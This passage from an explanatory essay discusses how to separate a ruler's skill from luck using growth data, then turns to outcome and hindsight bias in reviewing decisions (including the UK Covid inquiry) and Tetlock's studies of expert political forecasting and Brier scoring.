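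Autocrats are not over-represented among the leaders whose effects on growth can be distinguished from luck. Easterly and Pennings estimated that leader effects vary somewhat more in autocracies than in established democracies (a spread of 1.35 percentage points against 1.04), but yearly growth is almost twice as noisy in autocracies (5.0 against 2.6). Autocrats probably affect growth more, but their individual effects are harder to identify.

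Individual names on the list deserve some scepticism. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon appear among the bad rulers, partly because the method groups the United States with Europe, which was growing fast after the war. Emílio Médici appears among the good ones for Brazil's boom of the early 1970s, though people often credit his finance minister with it. The names also change depending on the source of the growth data, which autocrats may have falsified.

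If a ruler's reforms keep raising growth for decades, the later gains come under successors, and the method attributes them to the country rather than the ruler. Easterly and Pennings admit that they may give too little credit to leaders like Deng and Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently. The same could be true of X, if X has spent eight years building schools.

### How much credit President X deserves

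The method needs only a few facts about President X. Suppose the growth figures are per person, X's country had seven other rulers over 42 years, and the spreads are the same as in the simulation. The country's growth exceeded the region's by 3 percentage points a year under X and by 1 point under the others, so *G* is 3 and *H* is 1.

*γ = 1 / (1 + 25/42 + 2.25/7) = 0.522*

*ψ = 2.25 / (2.25 + 1 × 0.478 + 25/8) = 0.384*

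*estimate = 0.384 × (3 − 0.522 × 1) = 0.95*

The best estimate is that X added 0.95 points a year, about half of the 2 points from the simple comparison. The standard deviation of this estimate is 1.5 × √(1 − 0.384), or 1.18 points, so there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between about −1.4 and +3.3 (0.95 ± 1.96 × 1.18). There is about a 21% chance that the country grew more slowly under X than it would have under an average ruler.

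The table shows how the answer would change if X had kept up the same pace for sixteen years, or if the country's growth had been half as noisy.

| | Estimated leader effect | 95% interval | Chance that X did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years, noise of 5 | +0.95 | −1.4 to +3.3 | 21% |
| Sixteen years, noise of 5 | +1.30 | −0.7 to +3.3 | 10% |
| Eight years, noise of 2.5 | +1.56 | −0.1 to +3.2 | 4% |

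All of these intervals include zero. With noise of 5, X would have to keep up the same pace for 42 years before the interval excluded zero, which would be too late to help the voter much.

But the voter only has to choose between X and the challenger. If the challenger is an average ruler as far as anyone knows, with the usual spread of 1.5 points, there is about a 69% chance that X is better for growth. If she cares only about growth, she should vote for X, though not with much confidence. She shouldn't expect another eight years of 5% growth, because most of the unusual part of X's record was probably luck, which may not continue.

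The calculation may still overstate X's skill because it treats the eight years as independent tests. If X's luck lasted from one year to the next, the weight on X's record should be lower than 0.38.

The calculation also assumes that X would govern equally well in every term. In a 2024 working paper, the economist Xiangyu Shi found that in democracies with term limits, the link between leaders' ability and their economic performance weakens over their time in office but jumps in the term before the last. The pattern was clearest in presidential systems and absent in countries that don't elect their leaders. Shi attributes it to politicians behaving differently when they want to be re-elected. If X's next term would be the last one allowed, X built the current record while still needing the voter's support, and may do less well without that pressure.

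### Voters who reward luck

Most voters don't calculate weights, and some evidence suggests that they don't allow for luck at all. In *Presidential success and the world economy*, Campello and Zucco (2016) studied Latin American countries whose economies depend heavily on foreign money and the prices of the commodities they export. Presidents have little control over either. When American interest rates are low, for example, investors look for better returns abroad and lend more to countries like Brazil.

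Campello and Zucco combined commodity prices and American interest rates into one measure of "good economic times". In Good Authority's *Do Brazilian voters distinguish merit from luck?*, they explain that it largely accounts for presidents' popularity and their chances of winning re-election or getting a chosen successor elected. Voters judged presidents by the economy but either didn't know or ignored that most of its performance came from abroad. This also weakens the incentive to govern well, because a president who expects the price of soya to decide the election has less to gain from a difficult reform.

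*The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success* disputes part of their account. It accepts that the world economy affects the region's politics, but argues that the size of the effect depends on how much control national policymakers have, not on the type of economy. If so, voters may have some sense of who is responsible, since they could be reacting to how a government uses the control it has. The evidence that presidents benefit from luck is stronger than the evidence that voters never take luck into account.

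Dictators have benefited in the same way. Talvi and Martinez (2025), in *Fifty years of economic and political cycles in Latin America*, describe how loans from international banks paid for big increases in public spending and property booms across the region in the years up to 1981, when military dictatorships made up 80% of its governments. At the time, people credited the boom to the order and stability the generals had restored. Then the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, raised interest rates to about 20% to stop inflation at home. The United States went into a deep recession, commodity prices plummeted, and Latin America's boom turned to bust, though the generals' economic skill had presumably not changed.

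The comparison of X's country with its neighbours already removes luck of this kind, as long as it affects the whole region.

### Whether autocrats do better than chance

The idea of the benevolent autocrat, who delivers growth because nobody can obstruct good policies, depends on famous cases such as Lee Kuan Yew. But growth varies partly by chance, so among hundreds of autocrats, a few will preside over booms by luck alone, and people remember those few. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) tests whether there are more successful autocrats than luck would produce.

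"How often do dictators have positive economic effects?" (Rizio and Skali, 2020) uses data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It tests whether growth under each autocrat was higher than the average for all countries and years, with a threshold that 2.5% of autocrats would pass by chance. In the main analysis 3.3% passed, which is not significantly more than 2.5%. In the same test for unusually low growth, 6.8% qualified, far more than chance predicts.

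They then compared growth before and after the successful autocrats took office and found no significant difference over five or ten years. They concluded that even these rulers mostly "ride the wave" of growth that had already begun. This is fairly strong evidence, because choosing rulers for high growth in office should make an increase more likely to appear even if they did nothing. Growth was significantly lower after the unsuccessful autocrats took power, but that is weaker evidence, because rulers chosen for low growth in office will usually compare badly with the years before them, as in Campbell's regression artifact.

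Some autocrats may be skilled even if a study finds no more successful ones than chance predicts. A ruler who adds a percentage point a year to growth will rarely pass the test in a country where growth swings by 5 points. Rizio and Skali also compare every autocrat with a world average, so autocrats are more likely to count as bad if their countries grow slowly under every ruler. Easterly and Pennings adjust for region and country, and the rulers they list from outside the established democracies are split almost evenly, with 15 good and 13 bad.

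The evidence on types of government is better than the evidence on individual rulers. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found that autocracies dominated by one person grow more slowly than other autocracies, and linked this to low investment, poor public services and conflict. A voter deciding whether to let a ruler abolish the legislature can learn more from what usually happens to countries under one-person rule than from eight years of growth under that ruler.

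### Wars and crises

Economic growth is the easiest part of a ruler's record to test, because there is a new figure every year. Wars, banking crises and epidemics are much rarer. Suppose skilled rulers handle a crisis well 70% of the time and unskilled ones 50% of the time, and a voter initially thinks a ruler is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. After the ruler handles one crisis well, the chance that the ruler is skilled is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. It would take nine successes in a row to raise it above 95%.

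Nine crises would be enough to separate a ruler's skill from luck only if they all tested the same skill. Even two bank runs can need opposite treatment if one starts with a rumour and the other with worthless loans.

Researchers face the same shortage of cases. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after rulers died, but they warned that such conflicts may be too rare for their test to detect an effect. Easterly and Pennings found that trying to allow for wars made little difference to their estimates of leader effects, perhaps because wars affect economies in such different ways. Judges also have no good way to decide whose fault a war is. Leaving a war's damage out of a ruler's record excuses a president who started it, while counting the damage penalizes a president whose country was attacked.

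For these events, a ruler's decisions are better evidence of her skill than the results are. How her advisers and officials worked is also useful evidence, since many of them will handle the next crisis too.

### Whether disasters are easier to judge

The formulas treat good and bad rulers alike, so a terrible record is clearer evidence than a good one only if it is more extreme. For X's country, with the same eight years and the same noise, the interval would exclude zero if growth were above about 8.5% a year or below about −3.5%. Eight years at 8.5% would nearly double the economy, and eight years at −3.5% would shrink it by a quarter. Bad records can be more extreme, though, because an economy can collapse faster than it can grow.

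Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president in 1991, has the worst estimate on Easterly and Pennings's list, −3.5 points a year. Haiti's economy shrank by 7%, 8% and 15% over the next three years. Chad did even worse under Goukouni Oueddei, shrinking by an average of 16% a year for three years. But Chad's growth is so erratic that Easterly and Pennings could not rule out a leader effect of zero for him.

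Even a clear collapse may have several causes. Foreign governments imposed the sanctions that crippled Haiti, but they did so because of the coup, so it seems fair to blame Cédras for much of the damage. The government of Cambodia's Lon Nol, who has the second-worst estimate, was fighting a civil war against the Khmer Rouge. His policies probably influenced the war, but it also had causes outside his control.

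It is much easier to rule out luck when a judge can trace the harm to a ruler's decision. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine, and researchers have found more lasting damage in the parts of China where officials pursued it most intensely. Easterly and Pennings's list can't include Mao because he took power before their growth data begin, but a judge doesn't need an estimate of his effect on growth to judge the famine. According to Rizio and Skali, Mobutu Sese Seko amassed a fortune of about $5 billion while income per person in Zaire fell by at least half, and in 1977 his relatives took $71 million from the national bank. Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic had schoolchildren killed for protesting against uniforms that his wife's company made.

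Booms are harder to trace to one ruler. A ruler can cause a famine by ordering officials to seize grain, but growth depends on the work of thousands of firms and officials, many of whom would have done the same under someone else. Hayato Ikeda, Japan's prime minister in the early 1960s, has a better claim to credit than most. He set a target of doubling income per person within a decade and introduced tax, trade and spending policies to reach it. His estimated effect of 2.8 points a year is the second highest on the list. But three other Japanese prime ministers from the 1950s and 1960s are also among the 26 good rulers. Either Japan was remarkably lucky in its leaders, or much of the growth came from something they had in common, such as the country's recovery from the war.

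## Judging the decision apart from its result

When a ruler's results are mostly noise, a judge can look at her decisions instead. The agriculture minister who sold the grain reserve before a rainy year made a reckless decision and had a good result. A reasonable decision can also have a bad result. Suppose a property company offers a man who visits its cottages a choice between $200 and a gamble with an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so it is a reasonable choice unless he badly needs the $200. If he gambles and gets nothing, his decision was still reasonable, because the result can't change how good the decision was.

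Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, put this gamble to students in one of five experiments. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students gave the man's decision to gamble an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the safe choice of taking the $200 higher when the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1) than when it would have paid $300 (9.3). Rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it happened to turn out is called outcome bias.

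### Outcome bias

Most of Baron and Hershey's other cases were medical. In their first experiment, 20 students rated fifteen decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor chose to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher.

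The students knew the same odds as the doctor, so they could learn nothing from the result about how well he had decided, and most of them accepted this. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but they had still favoured the successful decisions.

Another experiment comes closer to what voters do, because 29 students also had to predict each doctor's future competence. They knew that the doctor didn't perform the operation and had no more information than they did. Baron and Hershey discarded the predictions of anyone who thought results should count. On a scale from 0 to 100, the remaining students still rated doctors 3.4 points higher after good outcomes, a small difference where there should have been none.

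In the last experiment, 111 students imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of red and black. The other student drew once from each. Participants then said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to give that student the power to choose for them again. When the student had started with the mystery deck and won twice, 13 participants became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

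Yet the losing student had decided better. The loser drew a black card from the mystery deck, which was a reason to switch to the ordinary one, and switched. The winner drew a red card, which was a reason to stay with the mystery deck, but switched anyway. Participants therefore tended to trust the luckier student over the one who had made better use of the evidence.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer from memory, as many of the original students had. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Dividing each gap by the spread of the ratings gives effect sizes (*d*) of 1.10 for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient.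 Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The original effect sizes were 0.53 and 0.21, but the designs differ too much for a close comparison.

The replication used only one scenario. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so the replication can't show whether success raises a rating or failure lowers it. Most participants thought that results should count. The 44 who said results shouldn't count still showed the bias (*d* = 0.64), though the margin of error for such a small group runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

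Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence from outside medicine. Basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that provides very little information. Investors' trust in a financial agent depends on how the agent's risky investments turned out, even when chance alone determined the results.

### Hindsight bias

Participants in these experiments knew the odds. Someone judging a government usually has to estimate them afterwards, and hindsight bias distorts the estimate by making a known result seem more foreseeable than it was. The classic evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. One group didn't know the ending.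 He told each of four other groups that a different one of the endings had happened, so three of those groups had false information.

Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who had read a supposed result thought it more likely than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading a result also changed how students judged the evidence. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1.

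Fischhoff then asked other students to ignore the result and answer as they would have without it. The increase was still 9.2 points. He also asked students to guess what people who didn't know the result had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. A judge of a past government has to make a similar guess. People also misremember their own earlier forecasts, recalling that they gave the actual result a higher probability than they did.

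Hindsight bias has since been the subject of more than 800 papers, according to Roese and Vohs (2012), but the average effect is modest. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between people's estimates and whether they knew the result, which they called small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. The two figures roughly agree, since a correlation of .17 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35.

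Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks these replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants (*d* = 0.60), and two failures. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the failures, which found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a *d* of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure may come from the same data, because its conclusion has nearly identical wording. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it is smaller and less reliable than its fame suggests.

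A small bias can still reverse a reviewer's judgment. Suppose forecasters give a storm a 10% chance of hitting a port. Closing the port would cost $20 million, and a storm that hit an open port would do $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the minister keeps the port open. Then the storm hits. If hindsight raises a reviewer's estimate of the risk by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points, she will think the expected damage was about $21 million and the minister should have closed the port.

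Showing her the original forecast would correct that mistake. But outcome bias could still lead her to rate the minister lower for taking a risk she agrees was worth taking. Baron and Hershey expected the two biases to combine in real life and distort judgments more than either would alone.

### Judging Britain's first lockdown

Both biases can affect political inquiries. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed in 1962 that the warnings of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor were hard to pick out among many irrelevant signals. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander Kimmel and President Roosevelt for missing the warnings.

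Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 is a recent case. Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) describes the report's most prominent number, a modelling estimate that locking down a week before 23 March 2020 could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

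Judging the government by that number means judging it by the result. The number is an estimate of the harm the delay caused, which matters a great deal, but we can't tell from it whether ministers should have foreseen that harm. A week's delay means four times as many infected people when the lockdown starts if infections double every three and a half days, but twice as many if they double every seven. Modellers can now work out how fast the virus was spreading, but ministers had to rely on whatever estimate they had in the middle of March.

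Hallett's criticism that Boris Johnson's government lacked urgency is about the decision itself, because investigators can check it against minutes and messages from the time. Johnson's defence is also about the decision. In Dawn's *Ex-PM Johnson hits back at 'incoherent' UK Covid report* (2025), he says that acting earlier "would have been to contradict the scientific advice we were getting", which was that the public might tire of restrictions that began too soon. If so, some of the blame belongs to his advisers, though he has an obvious interest in saying this. The United Kingdom also locked down later than most other European countries, which is evidence against him. Some of them had serious outbreaks sooner, but their example shows that ministers could have considered an earlier lockdown, regardless of how many people later died.

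Johnson also complains that the inquiry did not answer whether the lockdowns did more good than harm. He has a point, because an estimate of lives saved leaves out the harms. Trust the Evidence's *The Covid Inquiry*, a polemical blog post by critics of lockdowns, objects that the inquiry didn't examine the uncertainty in the modelling. Even if the estimate of 23,000 deaths is right, people who read it will probably think worse of the decision than if they had read only the advice ministers received.

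Results also affect which decisions get investigated. As Baron and Hershey observe, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A government that delayed just as long but was lucky might never have had to explain itself.

### How to review a decision

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might work. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. However, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues say in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (2025) that strategies for reducing the bias have been effective in various areas. So it is safer to change what reviewers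 see than to rely on them to be careful.

One way to judge a decision apart from its result is to use records written before anyone knew the result. Accounts written afterwards are suspect even when nobody means to mislead. Meuer (2022) notes that earlier research had found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles. A useful record would list the options, the estimated chance of each important outcome, and the advice the minister rejected and why. The reviewer could then read the odds instead of guessing them, which would prevent much of the hindsight bias. Outcome bias would persist, since Baron and Hershey's students were given the exact odds and were still biased. Officials who expect an inquiry may also write the record to protect themselves.

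A reviewer who doesn't know the result can't be swayed by it, so hiding the result should prevent both biases. Medicine clearly needs this, since a 2019 study by Banham-Hall and Stevens, cited in Schachtman Law's *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that hindsight strongly affects how clinicians rate the care described in old case notes. In politics, the result of a war or a pandemic can't be hidden, but hiding results could work for routine decisions such as loans to companies, building contracts or parole. An inspector could also review a decision before its result is known, or draw decisions at random so that lucky ones get the same scrutiny as unlucky ones. Whoever prepares the file shouldn't know the result either, because Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts mattered once they thought they knew the result.

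Reviewers who do know the result can at least compare the choice with the other options available at the time. In the port example, a reviewer might find that the minister could also have moved the most valuable ships for $3 million, which would have cut the storm damage to $40 million. Aiyer and colleagues describe research by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers highlighted the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a judgment.

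| Option | Cost without a storm | Cost with a storm | Expected cost at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the port open | $0 | $100m | $10m |
| Move the most valuable ships | $3m | $43m | $7m |
| Close the port | $20m | $20m | $20m |

Keeping the port open was better than closing it, but the minister should have moved the ships. Failing to move them would have been just as much of a mistake if the storm had missed, though probably nobody would have noticed.

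### When results are fair evidence

The main objection to judging decisions this way is that outsiders often can't see what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this, and they distinguish information that only the decision-maker has, information that only the judge has (usually the result), and information that both have. If the decision-maker had important information that the judge lacks, the result is a clue to what it was. They think it reasonable to suspect that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident came from bad decisions if the judge has no other evidence.

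How strongly a failure suggests carelessness depends on how much more often careless people fail than careful ones. Suppose careful space agencies lose one flight in 100 and careless ones lose one in 20, and a judge initially thinks an agency is equally likely to be either. After one lost flight, the chance that the agency is careless is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83%. A lost war may be much weaker evidence of carelessness, and one well-handled crisis is weak evidence of a ruler's skill. In either case, the judge should rely much less on the result once she can read the files on the decision. If they show that the agency made every check it could, the 83% no longer applies.

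A decision-maker should also know the results of earlier decisions. A minister can call her first failed loan to the state airline bad luck, but by the tenth she has plenty of evidence about the odds. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. Earlier draws help you predict the next one if you don't know what is in the deck, but not if the deck is ordinary and you put each card back.

They also say that judging by results makes most sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew, as politicians often do. A president who orders a raid on the basis of secret intelligence can always claim that it looked reliable, and voters can't check. If she refuses to let even an independent committee read the file, voters can reasonably give the result more weight, because a president with a good excuse would usually want somebody to confirm it.

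## Scoring experts' forecasts: Tetlock's studies

The minister who kept the port open relied on forecasters who gave the storm a 10% chance of hitting it. The storm hit, but that doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong, because storms with a 10% chance should hit one time in ten. To judge whether their numbers can be trusted, we need many of their forecasts. If they gave a hundred storms a 10% chance and forty hit, the next minister should treat their 10% as something like 40%.

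### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is how much higher the probabilities she gives to events that happen are than those she gives to events that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

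The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of both. It compares each probability with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*Brier score = the average of (probability − outcome)²*

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

If an adviser calls ten events 80% likely and five of them happen, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each of those five and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each of the others, for an average of 0.34. Lower scores are better, so she did worse than someone with no idea who says 50% every time, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

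Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, show how to split the score to find out what went wrong. They group the forecasts by the probability stated. If *f* is that probability and *o* is the share of events in the group that happened, then

*Brier score = the average of (f − o)² + the average of o × (1 − o)*

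The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, is smallest when the forecaster has separated the events that happen from those that don't. The table applies the formula to three people who forecast the same ten events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% every time | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Says 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
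| Says 80% for five events (four happen) and 20% for five (one happens) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The adviser and the person who always says 50% are equally bad at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The adviser scores worse only because her forecasts were overconfident.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an adviser believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the squaring, she could expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would gain by pretending to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

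The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. It is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 70% scores 0.36, one who gave it 20% scores 1.61, and one who called it impossible gets an infinitely bad score. The worst possible Brier score is 1.

Neither score means much unless you know how hard the questions were. If only one event in ten happens, someone who always says 10% scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A score of 0.09 would therefore be unimpressive for forecasts of coups, which are rare, but excellent for forecasts of close elections. A fair test compares forecasters with other people, or with a simple rule, on the same questions.

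### Twenty years of political forecasts

Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union, and continued until 2003. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007), he recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". He asked them about subjects inside and outside their fields.

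Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. In another example, from Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the outcomes were economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. The events lay one to five years ahead.

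Published counts of the forecasts differ. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000, *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000, and Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361. The most likely explanation is that the largest number counts the three probabilities in each forecast separately. If so, dividing it by three gives about 27,450 forecasts, which is close to the smaller counts and amounts to roughly 97 per expert.

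Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with chance, with forecasts by Berkeley psychology undergraduates, and with statistical rules. For chance, he gave each of the three outcomes a probability of a third. Commentators described this as a chimpanzee throwing darts, although Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that no chimpanzees took part. Some of the statistical rules predicted that each outcome would happen as often as it had in the recent past, and others predicted that the latest trend in each country would continue. The most elaborate were formal models that economists use to project one series of figures from its own past and from other series.

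Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces the results on a combined measure of accuracy, where higher scores are better and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules based on how often outcomes occurred recently | −0.045 to −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs (experts with one big theory) | −0.025 |
| Chance | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Foxes (experts who draw on many ideas) | 0.015 |
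| Rules that extend each country's trend | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |

The average expert did slightly better than chance but clearly worse than rules that extended the trend. The best human forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the formal models explained 47% on average. The choice of formula still matters when replacing an adviser, because some simple rules relied on recent frequencies, which are a poor guide when the world is changing, and did worse than both the experts and chance.

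The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, those forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if the experts had always said 50%. Saying 70% instead would have improved their score to 0.21, even if they knew no more about politics.

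### Expertise, fame, foxes and hedgehogs

Overcoming Bias reports that education, years of experience, academic or non-academic work and access to classified information had no statistically significant link to forecasting accuracy. Experts struggled to forecast events in their own field better than experts from other fields did. Collins says that knowing a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

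The better-known experts made slightly worse forecasts. Tetlock's explanation is that television producers prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who thinks little will probably change. The guest who expects little change will usually be right. A voter who gets her forecasts from television therefore hears slightly worse experts, on average, than if she picked them at random.

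Left-wing and right-wing experts were about equally accurate, although moderates tended to do a little better than extremists. Accuracy depended most on how the experts reasoned. Tetlock borrowed a distinction that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had taken from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply a favourite theory, such as free-market economics or Marxism, to everything. Foxes combine ideas from several sources, doubt grand theories and change their minds more easily.

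The gap between foxes and hedgehogs was several times larger than the gap between the average expert and chance. The best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Foxes did better in their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs did worse, apparently because their extra knowledge gave them more material to support the theory they already held. Hedgehogs with extreme political views did worst.

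Foxes also learned more from surprises. After an unexpected result, Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their mind, given the odds they had stated earlier. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. Hedgehogs also made more excuses for their failed forecasts.

Open-mindedness sometimes hurt the foxes, though. Tetlock asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada, with different combinations of elections, referendums and recessions, and to give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but Collins reports that they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 for the foxes, who found something plausible in nearly every scenario. When the foxes scaled their probabilities down to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. A cabinet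 that asks its advisers to imagine dozens of scenarios may get worse probabilities, even if the exercise helps it prepare.

Hedgehogs are more useful in groups. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because pessimists' extreme errors cancelled out optimists'. Tschoegl, who had worked as an economic forecaster in Tokyo, noticed that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He and Armstrong suggest, as a rule of thumb, consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog. If a government listens to only one hedgehog, perhaps because the minister shares the hedgehog's theory, nothing offsets that hedgehog's errors.

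### What the chimpanzee comparison showed

Foxes beat chance in the study and hedgehogs did worse than chance, but the popular summary is that experts did no better than chimpanzees. Tetlock's own writing is partly responsible. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes his 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, which calls the average expert "roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee". That is a fair description of the average, but it leaves out the difference between the two groups.

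Tetlock and colleagues later objected that reviewers had exaggerated how badly the experts did, and said the book did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees. In 2016 Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the many experts who opposed leaving. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*.

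The study contradicts the claim, made in some reviews, that experts predict no better than the rest of us. The Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than chance, and the general public might well have done worse still, since the undergraduates attended a selective university. The experts had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields, but a voter who replaces an expert's forecast with her own guess will probably lose accuracy.

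The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known criticism of the comparison. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, he pointed out that every question had to pass what Tetlock called the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. This left out questions on which experts agree, so the study could not measure how often they are right when they agree. Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* summarises his later review essay, in which he argued that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimpanzees. Tetlock had already divided the answers into three sensible ranges, so the chimpanzees' random guesses could not include absurd forecasts such as growth of a million per cent.

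The choice of questions can greatly change the result. Suppose experts score 0.24 on difficult yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 0.25. On an equal number of easy questions, such as whether France will invade Germany next year, they score 0.01 and guessing still scores 0.25. Combining the two sets lowers the experts' average to 0.125, which makes them look twice as good as chance even though their skill hasn't changed.

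Tetlock has since accepted much of this. He and his colleagues wrote that a fair question must be neither too hard nor too easy. Experts are bound to fail if asked who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and bound to succeed if asked whether Pakistan is more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. They proposed that people who disagree about the value of expertise take turns choosing the questions.

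Caplan is right that the study doesn't show economists to be wrong where most of them agree, such as on the harm done by tariffs. His objection explains why the experts did only slightly better than chance, but not why rules that extended each country's trend beat them on the same questions. A government that wants forecasts on contested questions therefore still has reason to start with the trend. Collins partly defends the experts, noting that they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake and probably didn't build a model for every question.

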